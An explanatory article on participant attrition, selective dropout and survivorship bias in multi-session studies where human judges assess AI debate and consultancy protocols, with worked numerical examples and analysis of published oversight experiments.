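# Attrition and Differential Dropout in Multi-Session Studies of Human Oversight of AI

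## How oversight studies run over many sessions, and how they lose judges

Attrition is the loss of participants, or of their data, from a study before its last measurement. It is an old problem in medical trials and in surveys that follow the same people for years. It also affects the much newer experiments on human oversight of AI, in which people judge whether an AI system's answers or arguments are right. Many of these experiments run for weeks. Some recruits never turn up, some stop halfway, and the researchers remove others. When the people who leave differ from those who stay, the accuracy measured at the end describes only those who stayed, but a reader can easily mistake it for the accuracy of everyone who started.

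### What an oversight study measures

Researchers run these experiments because they worry that AI systems will answer questions that the people supervising them cannot check. To reproduce this problem on a small scale, they choose questions whose answers they already know, give an AI system (or a human expert standing in for one) information that a human judge lacks, and ask the judge which answer is right. The procedure that helps the judge decide is called an oversight protocol. The main outcome is judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly.

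Two protocols recur in this literature. One is debate, in which two experts argue for opposing answers to the same question and attack each other's claims. The judge reads the exchange, and in some versions questions the experts, before picking an answer.

In a consultancy, a judge questions a single expert who argues for an assigned answer. The answer is wrong half the time, and the judge does not know whether it is right.

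In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The experts could read the whole story, but the judges saw only the experts' arguments and the short passages they quoted. With skilled human debaters as the experts, judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies. With the language model GPT-4 as the expert, there was no detectable difference (78% in debates and 80% in consultancies). In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stronger language models on similar questions. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for judges who saw no expert's arguments.

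Researchers look for effects of around ten points, and individual judges can differ by more than that. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Replacing a few judges could therefore change average accuracy as much as changing the protocol.

### Why one session is rarely enough

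Judges need practice. Khan and colleagues trained theirs for a week on 24 questions, then ran five weeks of trial batches, mainly to refine the experiment, though the judges also gained experience. The main results came from a later batch of 47 questions, spread over four weeks.

Skilled judges are also scarce. Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies between February and August 2023 from 19 people, twelve of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, so participants had to keep coming back. Comparing several protocols adds to each judge's workload. Khan and colleagues tested four (debate and consultancy, each with and without live questions from the human judge), and every judge worked under all four. They could not save time by showing a judge the same story twice, because the judge would already know something about it.

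A study can avoid repeat visits by holding only one session. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked each person to judge a single debate about a detective puzzle, to test whether rhetorical tricks sway judges. This design cannot show whether judges improve with practice, and the study still lost people, as described below.

### One recruit, stage by stage

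Many people who answer an advertisement for paid judging work go no further than the invitation and consent form. Screening can then remove most of those who remain. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) wanted judges with clear views about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people, shortlisted 158, and kept 68 after a further check for hasty or thin responses.

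If the student passes, the researchers randomly assign her to an arm, one of the conditions they are comparing. Some designs instead assign tasks to arms, so that each judge works under every protocol. She may then never begin the first session, which makes her a no-show. For example, in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), a study of debate between people that did not involve AI oversight, 91 of 315 recruits never registered for a session or could not take part.

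A judge who begins may miss a session and come back, or she may drop out, which means that she stops for good before the last session. Tedious online judging can drive away most of the people who start. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked people to pick the human-written text from each pair. People opened 315 judging sessions and finished 76. Tabach kept the answers from the unfinished sessions, so the final analysis includes 251 judges, most of whom did only part of the work. In an earlier phase of the project, where people wrote the texts, he attributed unfinished sessions to lack of time, lost interest and trouble with mobile browsers.

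Researchers may also remove a judge from the study. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept 21. They may also discard poor data from a judge who attended every session. Liu and colleagues received 400 completed submissions and discarded 31, from people who failed a check on the story or read faster than 400 words a minute.

Medicine has a standard way to report such numbers. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides a 30-item checklist for reports of randomised trials and a flow diagram that follows participants through enrolment, allocation to groups, follow-up and analysis. For each group, the checklist calls for the numbers assigned, treated and analysed, and for all losses and exclusions after randomisation, with reasons. It also covers who is included in each analysis and how the researchers handled missing data. CONSORT is a reporting standard and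 explicitly makes no recommendations for designing or analysing a trial, but its diagram needs little change for an oversight study. The diagram below shows an invented study with two arms and six sessions.

| Phase | Count | Debate arm | Consultancy arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Invited | 96 in all | |
| | Did not consent | 20 in all | |
| | Failed screening | 16 in all | |
| Allocation | Randomly assigned | 30 | 30 |
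| | No-shows | 3 | 2 |
| | Began session 1 | 27 | 28 |
| Follow-up | Dropped out | 6 | 9 |
| | Removed by the researchers | 1 | 2 |
| | Attended session 6 | 20 | 17 |
| | Of these, missed an earlier session | 4 | 3 |
| Analysis | Data discarded as poor | 2 | 1 |
| | Analysed for session 6 | 18 | 16 |

Of the 60 judges the researchers assigned, 34 remained. Only 30 were completers, judges who took part in every planned session, with 16 in the debate arm and 14 in the consultancy arm. That count is from before the researchers discarded anything.

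Published oversight studies seldom allow such a full reconstruction, often because they change what they count partway through. Rahman and colleagues count people until 68 remain, then switch to counting sessions, reporting 448 valid consultancies, an average of 6.6 per judge. That average could mean that all 68 judges did about the same number, or that a core of enthusiasts did far more than the many who did one or two and left. Liu and colleagues start their count from completed submissions, so the 400 excludes anyone who opened the study and gave up halfway.

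### Selective and differential attrition

Attrition is selective when it depends on something related to the outcome. In an oversight study, that means the chance of losing a judge varies with her skill or with anything correlated with skill, such as how tiring she finds the transcripts. Attrition is differential when the arms differ in how many judges leave or in which kinds of judges leave. A study with a single group can therefore have selective attrition but not differential attrition.

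A study can lose many judges without biasing its estimate of their accuracy. Suppose 20 of a study's 40 judges are strong and answer 80% of questions correctly, and the other 20 are weak and answer 60% correctly, for an average of 70%. If a server failure locks out half of the judges, ten strong and ten weak, the average is still 70%, though the estimate is less precise.

Suppose instead that the server works, but four of the 40 judges, all of them weak, leave because they find the task dispiriting. The loss is only 10%, yet the average of the remaining 36 is about 71%, one point higher than the full group's. That difference is small, but it comes from a loss that many readers would accept, while the server failure, which removed five times as many judges, did not shift the average in this way.

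Two such groups of 40, one judging debates and the other consultancies, might each lose ten people. If ten weak judges leave each arm, the loss is selective but not differential. Both averages are too high by the same amount, so the gap between the protocols is unchanged, provided that each protocol helps strong and weak judges equally. If the debate arm loses ten weak judges and the consultancy arm loses ten strong ones, the head counts still match, but the loss is differential and debate looks better than it is.

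Arms that lose similar shares of participants can still lose different kinds of people. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, the share of participants who reached the analysis ranged from 88.2% to 92.6% across four arms. These similar rates are reassuring about how many people each arm lost, but not about who left. The rates for the two smallest arms are also uncertain, with confidence intervals from about 77% to 98%.

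### Three hard cases

A judge who skips session 3 but returns for session 4 is neither a dropout, because she did not stop for good, nor a completer. Attrition covers lost data as well as lost people, so her missing answers count as attrition in session 3, even if session 4 has none. CONSORT's item on outcomes covers this case because it calls for the number of participants with available data at each time point.

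The distinction matters when reading real counts. Khan and colleagues assigned every batch of questions to all their judges, so 21 judges times the number of questions gives the most judgements that a batch could yield. The batch of 24 November 2023 had 16 questions and brought in 336 judgements, exactly the maximum. The next three reached roughly 86%, 95% and 72%. Taken alone, the last figure looks like an exodus. But the main test batch, which followed it, had 47 questions and 953 judgements, and since no judge answers a question twice, 20 people could have supplied at most 940. All 21 were still there. What the study lost in December was work that judges skipped or left unfinished, and a table of judges present at the start and the end would show no loss at all. (This arithmetic assumes that the researchers did not bring in replacements.)

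A judge recruited in month three does not count as attrition, because the study has lost nobody, but she does change the mix of judges. Her first session also falls in the same week as other judges' sixth, so averaging by calendar week blends first sessions with sixth ones. It is safer to number sessions by each judge's own order. A judge who was assigned at the outset but first turned up for session 2 technically meets the definition of a no-show, but the label is misleading because she is present and judging. It is sensible to fix in advance how late a judge may start, and to record session 1 as missed if she starts within that limit.

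In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges joined and left over seven months as their availability changed. Consultancies began only in June and AI debaters were added in July, so the mix of judges differed between conditions. The researchers checked their result with a statistical model that lets skill vary by judge. Human debate still beat human consultancy, but the difference was only just significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.0487).

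Judges whom the researchers dismiss for low scores did not choose to leave, so it is best to list them as removals and keep the word "dropout" for people who left voluntarily. The loss is selective because the researchers remove judges based on the outcome being measured. It can easily become differential too. If consultancy is the harder protocol, applying the same cut-off score to both arms will dismiss more people from the consultancy arm, and those who remain there will have a higher average score than the arm as a whole.

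Khan and colleagues chose their 21 judges by how much the judges agreed with one another and by the quality of their written explanations, without looking at the correct answers. This method probably still favored skilled judges, since good judges tend to converge on the right answer and so agree with one another.

### Losses before and after assignment

Whether losing judges damages the comparison between protocols depends largely on when it happens. Losses before random assignment cannot unbalance the arms, but they affect whom the result describes. All 21 judges in the main test of Khan and colleagues worked under all four protocols, so dismissing nine people beforehand did not favour debate over consultancy. However, the 88% accuracy is that of trained, hand-picked judges paid 35 dollars an hour. Debate with ordinary annotators would likely produce a different figure, quite possibly a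 lower one.

Random assignment makes the arms of a study alike on average, in skill and everything else, but losing participants afterward can undo that. *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials*, a paper on medical trials, warns that people excluded after allocation are unlikely to be representative of all participants. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 people after assignment, since each had a place in the assignment schedule and had read a debate before failing a check. One of the four rhetorical tricks in that study was to make one side's arguments longer. A limit on reading speed might well exclude more of the people given longer texts, which would make the exclusions uneven across conditions.

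Rahman and colleagues did not randomly assign judges to protocols. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debate phase, favouring thoughtful engagement and well-argued reasoning. Final accuracy was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy, but the 17 judges who were not picked count only towards the consultancy figure. Before any help from the AI, accuracy was similar in the two phases (63.2% and 61.4%). This suggests that the groups began with about the same knowledge of the subject, but not that they were equally good at weighing arguments, which the researchers had selected for. Comparing only the 51 judges who did both would remove this selection effect, although they would still have done debate second, after practice.

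If researchers randomise recruits at sign-up, a recruit who misses the first session counts as a loss from her assigned arm. If they randomise at the start of that session instead, she has not been assigned to an arm, so her absence cannot bias the comparison between arms.

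## Why the judges who remain look more accurate

Suppose a study recruits 100 judges for six sessions. In every session, half are strong and answer 80% of questions correctly, and the other half are weak and answer 60% correctly. Nobody learns or tires, and the questions stay equally hard. All 100 judges attend session 1, but only 60 attend session 6.

| Group | Accuracy | Attend session 1 | Attend session 6 | Leave | Chance of staying |
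|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong judges | 80% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Weak judges | 60% | 50 | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| All judges | | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Average accuracy | | 70% | 75% | 62.5% | |

Average accuracy in session 1 is 70%, because the two groups are the same size. In session 6 it is (45 × 80% + 15 × 60%) / 60, which is 75%. Each remaining judge is as accurate as she was at the start, so the whole rise comes from the departure of 40 judges who averaged 62.5%.

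The 75% is a correct average for the 60 people it covers. Reading it as the accuracy of the 100 who began is a mistake known as survivorship bias. (Whether a study should ever report the 75% is a question about what it set out to estimate, which comes later.)

A significance test does not protect against this bias. If each judge answers 20 questions per session, chance typically moves each session's average by about one point, so a five-point rise would be statistically significant. But the rise reflects a difference between the judges who started and those who stayed, and recruiting more judges would only measure that difference more precisely.

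### The covariance rule

The same reasoning works for any mix of judges. Let *a* be a judge's accuracy and *s* her chance of still being in the study at the session in question. A judge with a 90% chance of staying counts, on average, as nine-tenths of a person in the final session. The expected average of those who remain is therefore a weighted average, in which each judge's weight is her chance of staying:

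average accuracy of those who remain = average of (*a* × *s*) / average of *s*

The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together. It equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

covariance of *a* and *s* = average of (*a* × *s*) − average of *a* × average of *s*

Rearranging the second line and substituting it into the first gives the rule:

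average accuracy of those who remain = average accuracy of all + (covariance of *a* and *s*) / (average of *s*)

The last term is the bias. In the example, the average of *a* × *s* is half of 0.8 × 0.9 plus half of 0.6 × 0.3, which is 0.45. The product of the averages is 0.7 × 0.6, which is 0.42. The covariance is therefore 0.03, and dividing it by 0.6 gives 0.05, the five points in the table. The rule gives the result to expect in a large study when *s* is each judge's chance of staying, and it is exact when *s* records what happened, with 1 for a judge who stayed and 0 for one who left.

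The bias also equals the share of judges lost times the accuracy gap between stayers and leavers, because the average for all judges is a weighted average of the two groups. Here that is 40% × 12.5 points, which again gives five points. This form is easier to use on published studies because a reader usually knows the share lost and can try out plausible gaps.

The rule also limits the size of the bias. A covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the largest possible bias depends on how much judges differ in accuracy. In the example, where the standard deviation of accuracy is 10 points, losing a tenth of the judges can raise the average by at most 3.3 points, and losing 40% can raise it by at most 8.2. If all judges were equally accurate, any number of them could leave without changing the average.

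### When the bias is zero or negative

The bias is zero whenever the covariance is zero. This happens when dropout is unrelated to skill, as with a server failure, but it can also happen when skill strongly affects who leaves. Suppose that 25 judges are right 80% of the time, 50 are right 70% of the time and 25 are right 60% of the time. Many of the best leave because the work bores them and many of the worst because it frustrates them, so 10 remain from each of those groups, along with 40 from the middle. The average is still 70%, even though the attrition was selective and the remaining judges are more alike than the original ones.

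The bias is negative when skilled judges are more likely to drop out. If strong judges can find better-paid work elsewhere, the figures in the first example might be reversed, with 15 strong and 45 weak judges in session 6. The covariance is then −0.03 and average accuracy falls to 65%. A researcher who saw that fall might wrongly conclude that the judges were getting tired, or that the oversight protocol worked less well once its novelty had worn off.

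The same bias can appear even if nobody leaves. Studies often average over judgements rather than judges, so judges who complete more tasks count for more. If all 100 judges stay but each strong judge completes nine tasks and each weak judge three, the average accuracy over the 600 judgements is 75%. The rule still holds, with the number of tasks in place of the chance of staying.

### Why weaker judges might leave

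The most obvious reason is that many studies pay a bonus for correct answers, so weaker judges earn less and have less reason to stay. In an early debate experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired freelancers to judge answers to questions about a passage that they could read only for a limited time. In one condition the judges also read arguments by professional writers for each of two answers, followed by counter-arguments. Judges used a slider to show how sure they were. Under the first payment scheme, they earned 60 cents for a fully confident correct answer and lost 60 cents for a fully confident wrong one.

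The researchers worked out what different judges could expect to earn over 200 answers. A judge who was right 60% of the time could make at most 32 dollars by picking one level of confidence and keeping to it, while a judge who was right 75% of the time could make 60 dollars. At the same rates the strong judges in the invented example, who are right 80% of the time, could make 72 dollars. The weak ones are worth 32, which is hardly more than the 30 dollars for never committing to an answer. These sums came on top of basic pay, but they give strong judges a better reason to return. (Whether to pay such bonuses is a matter of design, for a later section.)

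Feedback might discourage weak judges. In the main task, Parrish and colleagues told judges after each question how much bonus they had earned, and sent them their overall accuracy before the next round. This was meant to help judges calibrate their confidence, but it also showed weak judges that they were doing badly. Khan and colleagues gave their judges no feedback after the initial training, to limit learning, so weak judges had less reason to be discouraged.

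If the ranking were public, others would also see how each judge performed. That might make low-ranked judges more likely to quit and high-ranked judges more likely to stay, and both effects would raise the covariance between accuracy and staying in the study. This is a guess, and it would be unwise to estimate the size of the effect without an experiment.

The effect of losing slow judges on measured accuracy is less clear. When a study pays by the task, slower judges earn less per hour, and the differences can be large. In a pilot by Parrish and colleagues in which judges could consult the passage, a quarter of the judgements took under 54 seconds and a quarter took over 195. Those times cover only the better half of the judges, so they cannot show whether slow judges were less accurate. Slow judges may be struggling, or they may be careful. Rahman and colleagues took the second possibility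 seriously enough to discard sessions with abnormally short completion times. If careful judges are slow and slow judges leave, the average accuracy of those who remain will be too low. With an hourly rate, such as the one Khan's judges received, slower judges do not earn less for their time.

These reasons vary in how much support they have. Simple arithmetic shows that a bonus can pay strong judges more. There is also evidence that judges find some tasks harder than others. In the study by Khan and colleagues, 16 of the 21 judges answered a survey, and 75% of them found debates easier to judge than consultancies. Neither fact shows that weak judges are the ones who leave. Parrish and colleagues had recruited from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk for an earlier experiment, and they moved to the freelancing site Upwork partly so that people would be more likely to finish a whole batch.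 The move shows that they expected some people to drop out, but not how skilled those people were. Of the causes Tabach gave for unfinished sessions, only lost interest is clearly connected with doing badly.

It is about as plausible that stronger judges leave more often. The freelancers on Upwork included teachers, writers and lawyers, whom the researchers chose because their experience suited the task, and such people have other clients. The students who judged for Michael and colleagues came and went as their availability changed, and the more talented debaters may well have been busier. It seems reasonable to expect weak judges to leave more often when pay and feedback depend on accuracy, and to have no firm expectation otherwise. A study with scores from session 1 can test this by comparing the first scores of judges who later left with those of judges who stayed.

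### When researchers remove judges

Researchers who remove judges for poor performance deliberately create the covariance between accuracy and staying in the study. The rule applies to these removals exactly as it does to people who quit, except that with removals the reason the judges left is known.

A modest entry test can produce almost the same group as the dropout in the first table, even if none of the 100 judges quits. Suppose each judge answers 20 qualifying questions before the main study, and the researchers keep everyone who gets at least 14 right. By the binomial distribution, about 91% of the strong judges and 25% of the weak ones would pass. That would leave about 46 strong judges and 12 or 13 weak ones, with a true average accuracy of nearly 76%.

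The remaining judges look even more accurate on the qualifying questions themselves. Those who pass average 80% on these 20 questions, because passing selects for luck as well as skill. On the next batch, when their luck is average again, they score 76%. Of the ten-point gap between the original 70% and the qualifying score of 80%, a little under six points come from the loss of less accurate judges and a little over four from luck. A study that counts the qualifying questions in its results therefore overstates the accuracy even of the judges it kept, and may seem to find that they got worse afterwards.

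Parrish and colleagues selected judges this way, in stages. They received 144 applications, rated 56 applicants as strong hires based on two short pieces of writing, and hired 32. In a pilot, these 32 judged questions first without seeing the passage and then after up to five minutes with it. The researchers kept the 16 who performed best after seeing the passage and gave them the main task. They stated that they wanted only high-performing judges. Because they reported accuracy from the main task and not from the pilot, lucky pilot scores did not inflate the reported accuracy.

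The reported accuracy still comes from the better half of a carefully chosen group. Under the first payment scheme, judges chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.8% with them, and abstained on roughly 7 or 8% of questions. The 16 rejected judges would presumably have done worse, by an unknown amount. If they were 10 points less accurate than the 16 who stayed, the rule gives a bias of five points, half the difference.

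Selection matters less for the comparison between reading arguments and not reading them, because the same judges worked in both conditions and a strong group raises both figures. It could still have shaped the finding that arguments did not help. The researchers ranked people by how well they did once they could read the passage, and people who quickly find the answer in the text may have little use for arguments about it. Weaker readers might have gained more from the arguments, or been misled more, but the experiment cannot test this because those readers were no longer in the study.

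Parrish and colleagues may also have lost some judges unintentionally. They tested for differences with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which needs results from every judge under every condition. Its reported degrees of freedom, 1 and 12, correspond to 13 judges, not 16. Three judges may have dropped out between rounds or missed a condition, but the researchers do not explain the difference.

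### How many judges worked for Khan and colleagues

When Khan and colleagues cut their pool from 30 judges to 21, they did not use the answer key, to avoid tuning the experiment to the correct answers. That choice also makes the procedure more realistic, because someone overseeing a more capable AI system would have no answer key either. If the nine removed judges were 10 points less accurate than the rest, cutting that 30% of the pool raised the average by three points under every protocol.

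After that, it is harder to establish how many judges were working. The researchers list ten experiments with people and give the number of questions and judgements in each, but not the number of judges. Since no judge could answer the same question twice, dividing judgements by questions gives the smallest possible number of judges. The table also compares the number of judgements in each experiment with the most that 21 judges could have made.

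| Start date | Questions | Judgements | Share of the maximum for 21 judges | Fewest judges possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2023 | 32 | 567 | 84% | 18 |
| 15 November | 16 | 152 | 45% | 10 |
| 16 November | 16 | 170 | 51% | 11 |
| 24 November | 16 | 336 | 100% | 21 |
| 30 November | 32 | 578 | 86% | 19 |
| 7 December | 16 | 318 | 95% | 20 |
| 12 December | 16 | 241 | 72% | 16 |
| 20 December (main test) | 47 | 953 | 97% | 21 |
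| 10 January 2024 | 24 | 480 | 95% | 20 |
| 12 January | 32 | 519 | 77% | 17 |

The two low totals in mid-November may reflect a one-time split of the judges between two batches rather than absence. Those batches started a day apart, and together they received 322 judgements, close to the 336 that 21 judges would give on a single batch of 16 questions. If the researchers did not split the judges, about half of the possible work is missing from each batch. The other totals rise and fall without a trend, which looks more like judges sometimes being too busy to finish a batch than like a pool steadily losing members.

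Uneven work could still bias the smaller batches if the better judges did more of it. In the batches that used versions of GPT-4 as debaters, accuracy in debates without live questions stayed between 86% and 92%, though participation varied widely. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because the questions, prompts and models also changed. The main test is much less vulnerable to this bias. It lacks 34 of 987 possible judgements, and even if those would have been 20 points less accurate than the rest, including them would lower the average by only 0.7 points.

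The results of Khan and colleagues also bear on how removing weak judges affects different protocols. Their judges differed less from one another in debates than in consultancies, where accuracy depended heavily on how well a judge could resist a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. According to the covariance rule, the bias grows with the spread in accuracy. Removing weak judges should then raise accuracy more in consultancy than in debate, and so make the advantage of debate look smaller than it would be among ordinary people, which is the reverse of what critics of debate experiments might suspect. Part of the difference in spread is probably chance, since each judge saw only about 23 questions per type of protocol, and scores near 78% vary more by chance than scores near 88%.

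### Consultancy first, debate second

The study by Rahman and colleagues is harder to read, because the removal of judges, from 68 to 51, came between the two protocols it compared. The number of sessions per judge confirms that the published comparison covers different groups of people. The 448 debates work out at 8.8 each for 51 judges. If the consultancy result, which also rests on 448 sessions, had covered only the same 51, its average would have been 8.8 as well, and not the 6.6 in the paper. The caption to the diagram of the experiment describes the two protocols as parallel, but the appendix on recruitment makes clear that debate came afterwards. (A later version of the paper by Rahman and colleagues covers climate change as well as COVID-19. The figures here come from the first.)

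This arrangement could favour debate in two ways. First, by the time the 51 judges saw their first debate, they had spent an average of more than an hour on consultancies, at about 11 minutes each. They knew the interface and the kind of claim, and had some experience of how GPT-4o argues when assigned the wrong side. Second, judges had to write at least 50 characters to the AI in each round and explain their decision at the end, and the researchers selected for thoughtful engagement and good reasoning, which should help a judge see through a bad argument.

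The first evidence against a large bias is what judges believed before they had heard from any AI. Each judge first gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, so 0 is perfect, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.266 before the consultancies and 0.272 before the debates. Both scores are slightly worse than always saying 50%, because judges were often confident and wrong. The initial accuracies were close too, as noted earlier. If the researchers had picked out the people who knew most about COVID-19, or if the first phase had taught the judges much about the subject, the score before the debates should have been clearly better than the score before the consultancies.

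But those scores, like the initial accuracies, measure what a judge already knew. They don't show whether she uses advice well by asking for the missing evidence, noticing when the AI has dodged a question, and keeping a correct answer under pressure.

The covariance rule can put a rough limit on the effect. Removing 17 of 68 judges removes a quarter of them, so selection could account for the whole ten-point gap between consultancy (60%) and debate (70%) only if the 17 were 40 points less accurate than the other 51, at 30% against 70%. A score of 30% is hard to reach, because the consultant argued for the correct answer in about half of the sessions, and a judge who always believed it would have scored about 50%. If the 17 did score 50% and judged a quarter of the sessions, the other 51 scored about 63% in consultancy, and selection would explain a little over three of the ten points.

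The same calculation gives very different results for the study's two groups of judges. Judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 were 55.9% accurate in consultancy and 71.1% accurate in debate. If the researchers removed a quarter of this group, and those removed scored 50%, selection explains only two of the 15 points. Sceptics were 64.3% accurate in consultancy and 69.0% accurate in debate. Under the same assumptions, selection could explain their entire 4.7-point gap, which was not statistically significant anyway. These estimates are illustrations, because the split of the 17 between the groups is unknown. Still, the advantage of debate among mainstream judges looks too large for selection to explain.

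These limits assume that a judge's skill matters equally under both protocols. If thoughtful judges gain more from a debate than others, selecting the 51 could have added more than three points. The limits also leave out the effects of practice, which depend on how judges change over sessions and are covered in the next section.

Rahman and colleagues also fitted a statistical model across both phases that gives each judge her own baseline, which should account for much of any lasting difference in skill. But the results they discuss from that model concern the judges' prior beliefs, and the ten-point advantage is a plain difference between the two averages. If their released data identify the judges, anyone can make the comparison among the 51 alone and replace the rough limit on selection with a measured figure.

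## When dropout looks like learning

Researchers who bring judges back for several sessions often want to know whether the judges improve with practice. The obvious check is to plot average accuracy by session. In the example of 100 judges, average accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, which looks like a learning curve, although no judge has improved.

### Splitting the rise into two parts

If a study records each judge's scores separately, it can divide the rise in average accuracy into two parts:

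rise = (session 6 average of those who stayed − their own session 1 average) + (session 1 average of those who stayed − session 1 average of everyone)

The first bracket is the within-judge change, or how far the remaining judges have moved from their own session 1 average. The second is the composition change, or how far that session 1 average was above or below the full group's. In the example, the 60 judges who attend session 6 average 75% in both session 1 and session 6, so the within-judge change is 0 points. They were already 5 points above the full group in session 1, so the composition change accounts for the whole rise.

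Real studies usually contain some of each. The table below adds two variations on the example. In the first, the same judges leave, but each strong judge gains 4 points by session 6 and the weak judges gain nothing. In the second, strong judges are more likely to leave (15 strong and 45 weak remain), and everyone who stays gains 5 points.

| What happens | Session 1, everyone | Session 1, those who stay | Session 6, those who stay | Rise | Within-judge change | Composition change |
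|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns, weak judges leave | 70% | 75% | 75% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Strong judges gain 4 points, weak judges leave | 70% | 75% | 78% | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Everyone gains 5 points, strong judges leave | 70% | 65% | 70% | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Dropout can hide learning as well as imitate it. In the last row, the plotted average stays flat at 70%, and a researcher who looked only at the plot would conclude that practice does nothing.

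The middle row shows a limit of the split. The within-judge change of 3 points is correct for the 60 judges who stayed. If all 100 had stayed, half would have gained 4 points and half nothing, for an average gain of 2. People who learn faster may well be more willing to continue, so the gain among those who stay can overstate what practice would do for a typical recruit.

### When completers seem to get worse

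Comparing completers only with themselves, as the split suggests, works in the first row of the table but can fail badly when luck affects who leaves.

Suppose 100 judges all have a true accuracy of 70%. Each session has only 20 questions, so chance alone typically moves a judge's score by about 10 points. For simplicity, let half of the judges score 80% in session 1 and the other half 60%, purely by luck. The judges see their scores, and the low scorers get discouraged. By session 6, 45 of the 50 high scorers remain, but only 15 of the 50 low scorers do.

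Those 60 judges averaged 75% in session 1. In session 6 their luck was no better than anyone else's, so they averaged 70%. Nobody's skill changed, and the average of everyone present was 70% in both sessions. But the completers' own scores fell by 5 points, which could be mistaken for an effect of fatigue or boredom.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When people are selected for a high score, part of that score is usually luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next test. This also explains why the judges who passed the qualifying test in the previous section scored 80% on it and 76% afterwards.

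The two versions of the example, one in which judges differ in skill and one in which they differ only in luck, look identical until the last session:

| Why scores differ in session 1 | Session 1, all 100 judges | Session 1, the 60 who stay | Session 6, the 60 who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Luck | 70% | 75% | 70% |

When scores differ because of skill, comparing completers' own scores across sessions correctly shows no learning, but comparing everyone present in each session gives the wrong answer. When scores differ because of luck, only the second comparison is correct.

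A researcher can't tell from session 6 scores whether weak or unlucky judges dropped out, because the judges who stayed may also have learned or tired by then. If all judges average 70% in session 1, and those who stay average 75% in both session 1 and session 6, weak judges may have left and nobody learned. Unlucky judges may also have left while the rest gained 5 points through practice. If the judges who stay instead fall from 75% to 70%, unlucky judges could have left with no other change, or weak judges could have left and the rest got worse.

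Using more of the data does not necessarily help. A researcher might want to include judges who left halfway, so she measures the change from each session to the next among everyone who attended both, and adds up the changes. If judges come and go for lasting reasons, this is a sensible method. But suppose that after every session, 90% of that session's lucky judges return and only 30% of the unlucky ones. Those who return will always have averaged 75% in the session before and 70% in the one after. The five changes add up to a fall of 25 points, with every judge at 70% throughout. (Only about eight of the 100 judges would reach session 6, so someone would probably notice.)

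### A second early measurement

Researchers can resolve the ambiguity by testing everyone twice before anyone can leave. In the first visit, they give each judge a second batch of 20 questions and do not tell her how she did on it. Suppose the judges who later stay averaged 75% on the first batch. If they were more skilled, they will average about 75% on the second batch too, but if they were only lucky, they will average about 70%.

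The second batch is also the better baseline for measuring learning, because luck on it did not affect who stayed. With this baseline, completers remain at 75% in the skill version and 70% in the luck version, and the researcher correctly finds no change in either.

This depends on judges not reacting to the second batch. A judge who finds it miserable may guess that she did badly, even if nobody tells her. Splitting an ordinary first session into two halves afterwards is a poor substitute, because if judges saw their score for the whole session, those who stayed were probably lucky on both halves.

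The researchers can also check how strongly judges' scores on the two halves correlate across all 100 judges. Nobody has left yet, so dropout cannot distort the correlation. If judges' scores differ only by luck, the correlation is about zero, and the more the differences reflect lasting skill, the closer it gets to 1.

Most studies will fall somewhere in between. In the main example, the true accuracies of 80% and 60% have a standard deviation of 10 points. On a batch of 20 questions, luck also has a standard deviation of about 10 points. Skill therefore accounts for about half of the variance in scores, and two such batches would correlate at about 0.5.

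Suppose that a judge's chance of staying rises linearly with her session 1 score, and that those who stay averaged 75% in that session, against 70% for all judges. On the next batch their lead would halve, and they would score 72.5%. Comparing completers with themselves would then show a fall of 2.5 points, and comparing everyone present at each session would show a rise of 2.5 points, although no judge had changed. Batches of 40 questions would reduce the problem, because skill would then account for about two-thirds of the variation in scores.

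Luck can bias a result even when researchers keep everyone's data. Suppose they average each judge's scores over the sessions she attended, then average over judges so that each person counts once. In the luck version, if everyone who leaves does so after session 1, this gives 67.5% rather than 70%. The 35 unlucky judges who left keep their average of 60%, while the lucky judges who stayed have five more ordinary sessions, which bring their average down from 80% to about 72%.

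Linnainmaa describes the same effect in mutual funds. Funds often disappear after poor results, so a study of surviving funds overstates how well funds perform. But Linnainmaa shows that including the closed funds makes estimates of the funds' skill too low. An oversight study that corrects for survivorship by averaging over all its judges could underestimate their skill in the same way.

### Traders who quit

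The evidence that quitting distorts learning curves comes mostly from outside AI. Finance researchers have long studied whether private investors improve with experience, and investors, like judges, are free to stop. Seru, Shumway and Stoffman (2009), in *Learning By Trading*, used nine years of records from a large sample of individual investors and found that they learned in two ways. Some improved, and others discovered that they were bad at trading and quit. The second kind of learning explained a substantial part of the overall improvement. They conclude that earlier research, which ignored the investors who quit, significantly overestimated how quickly investors improve.

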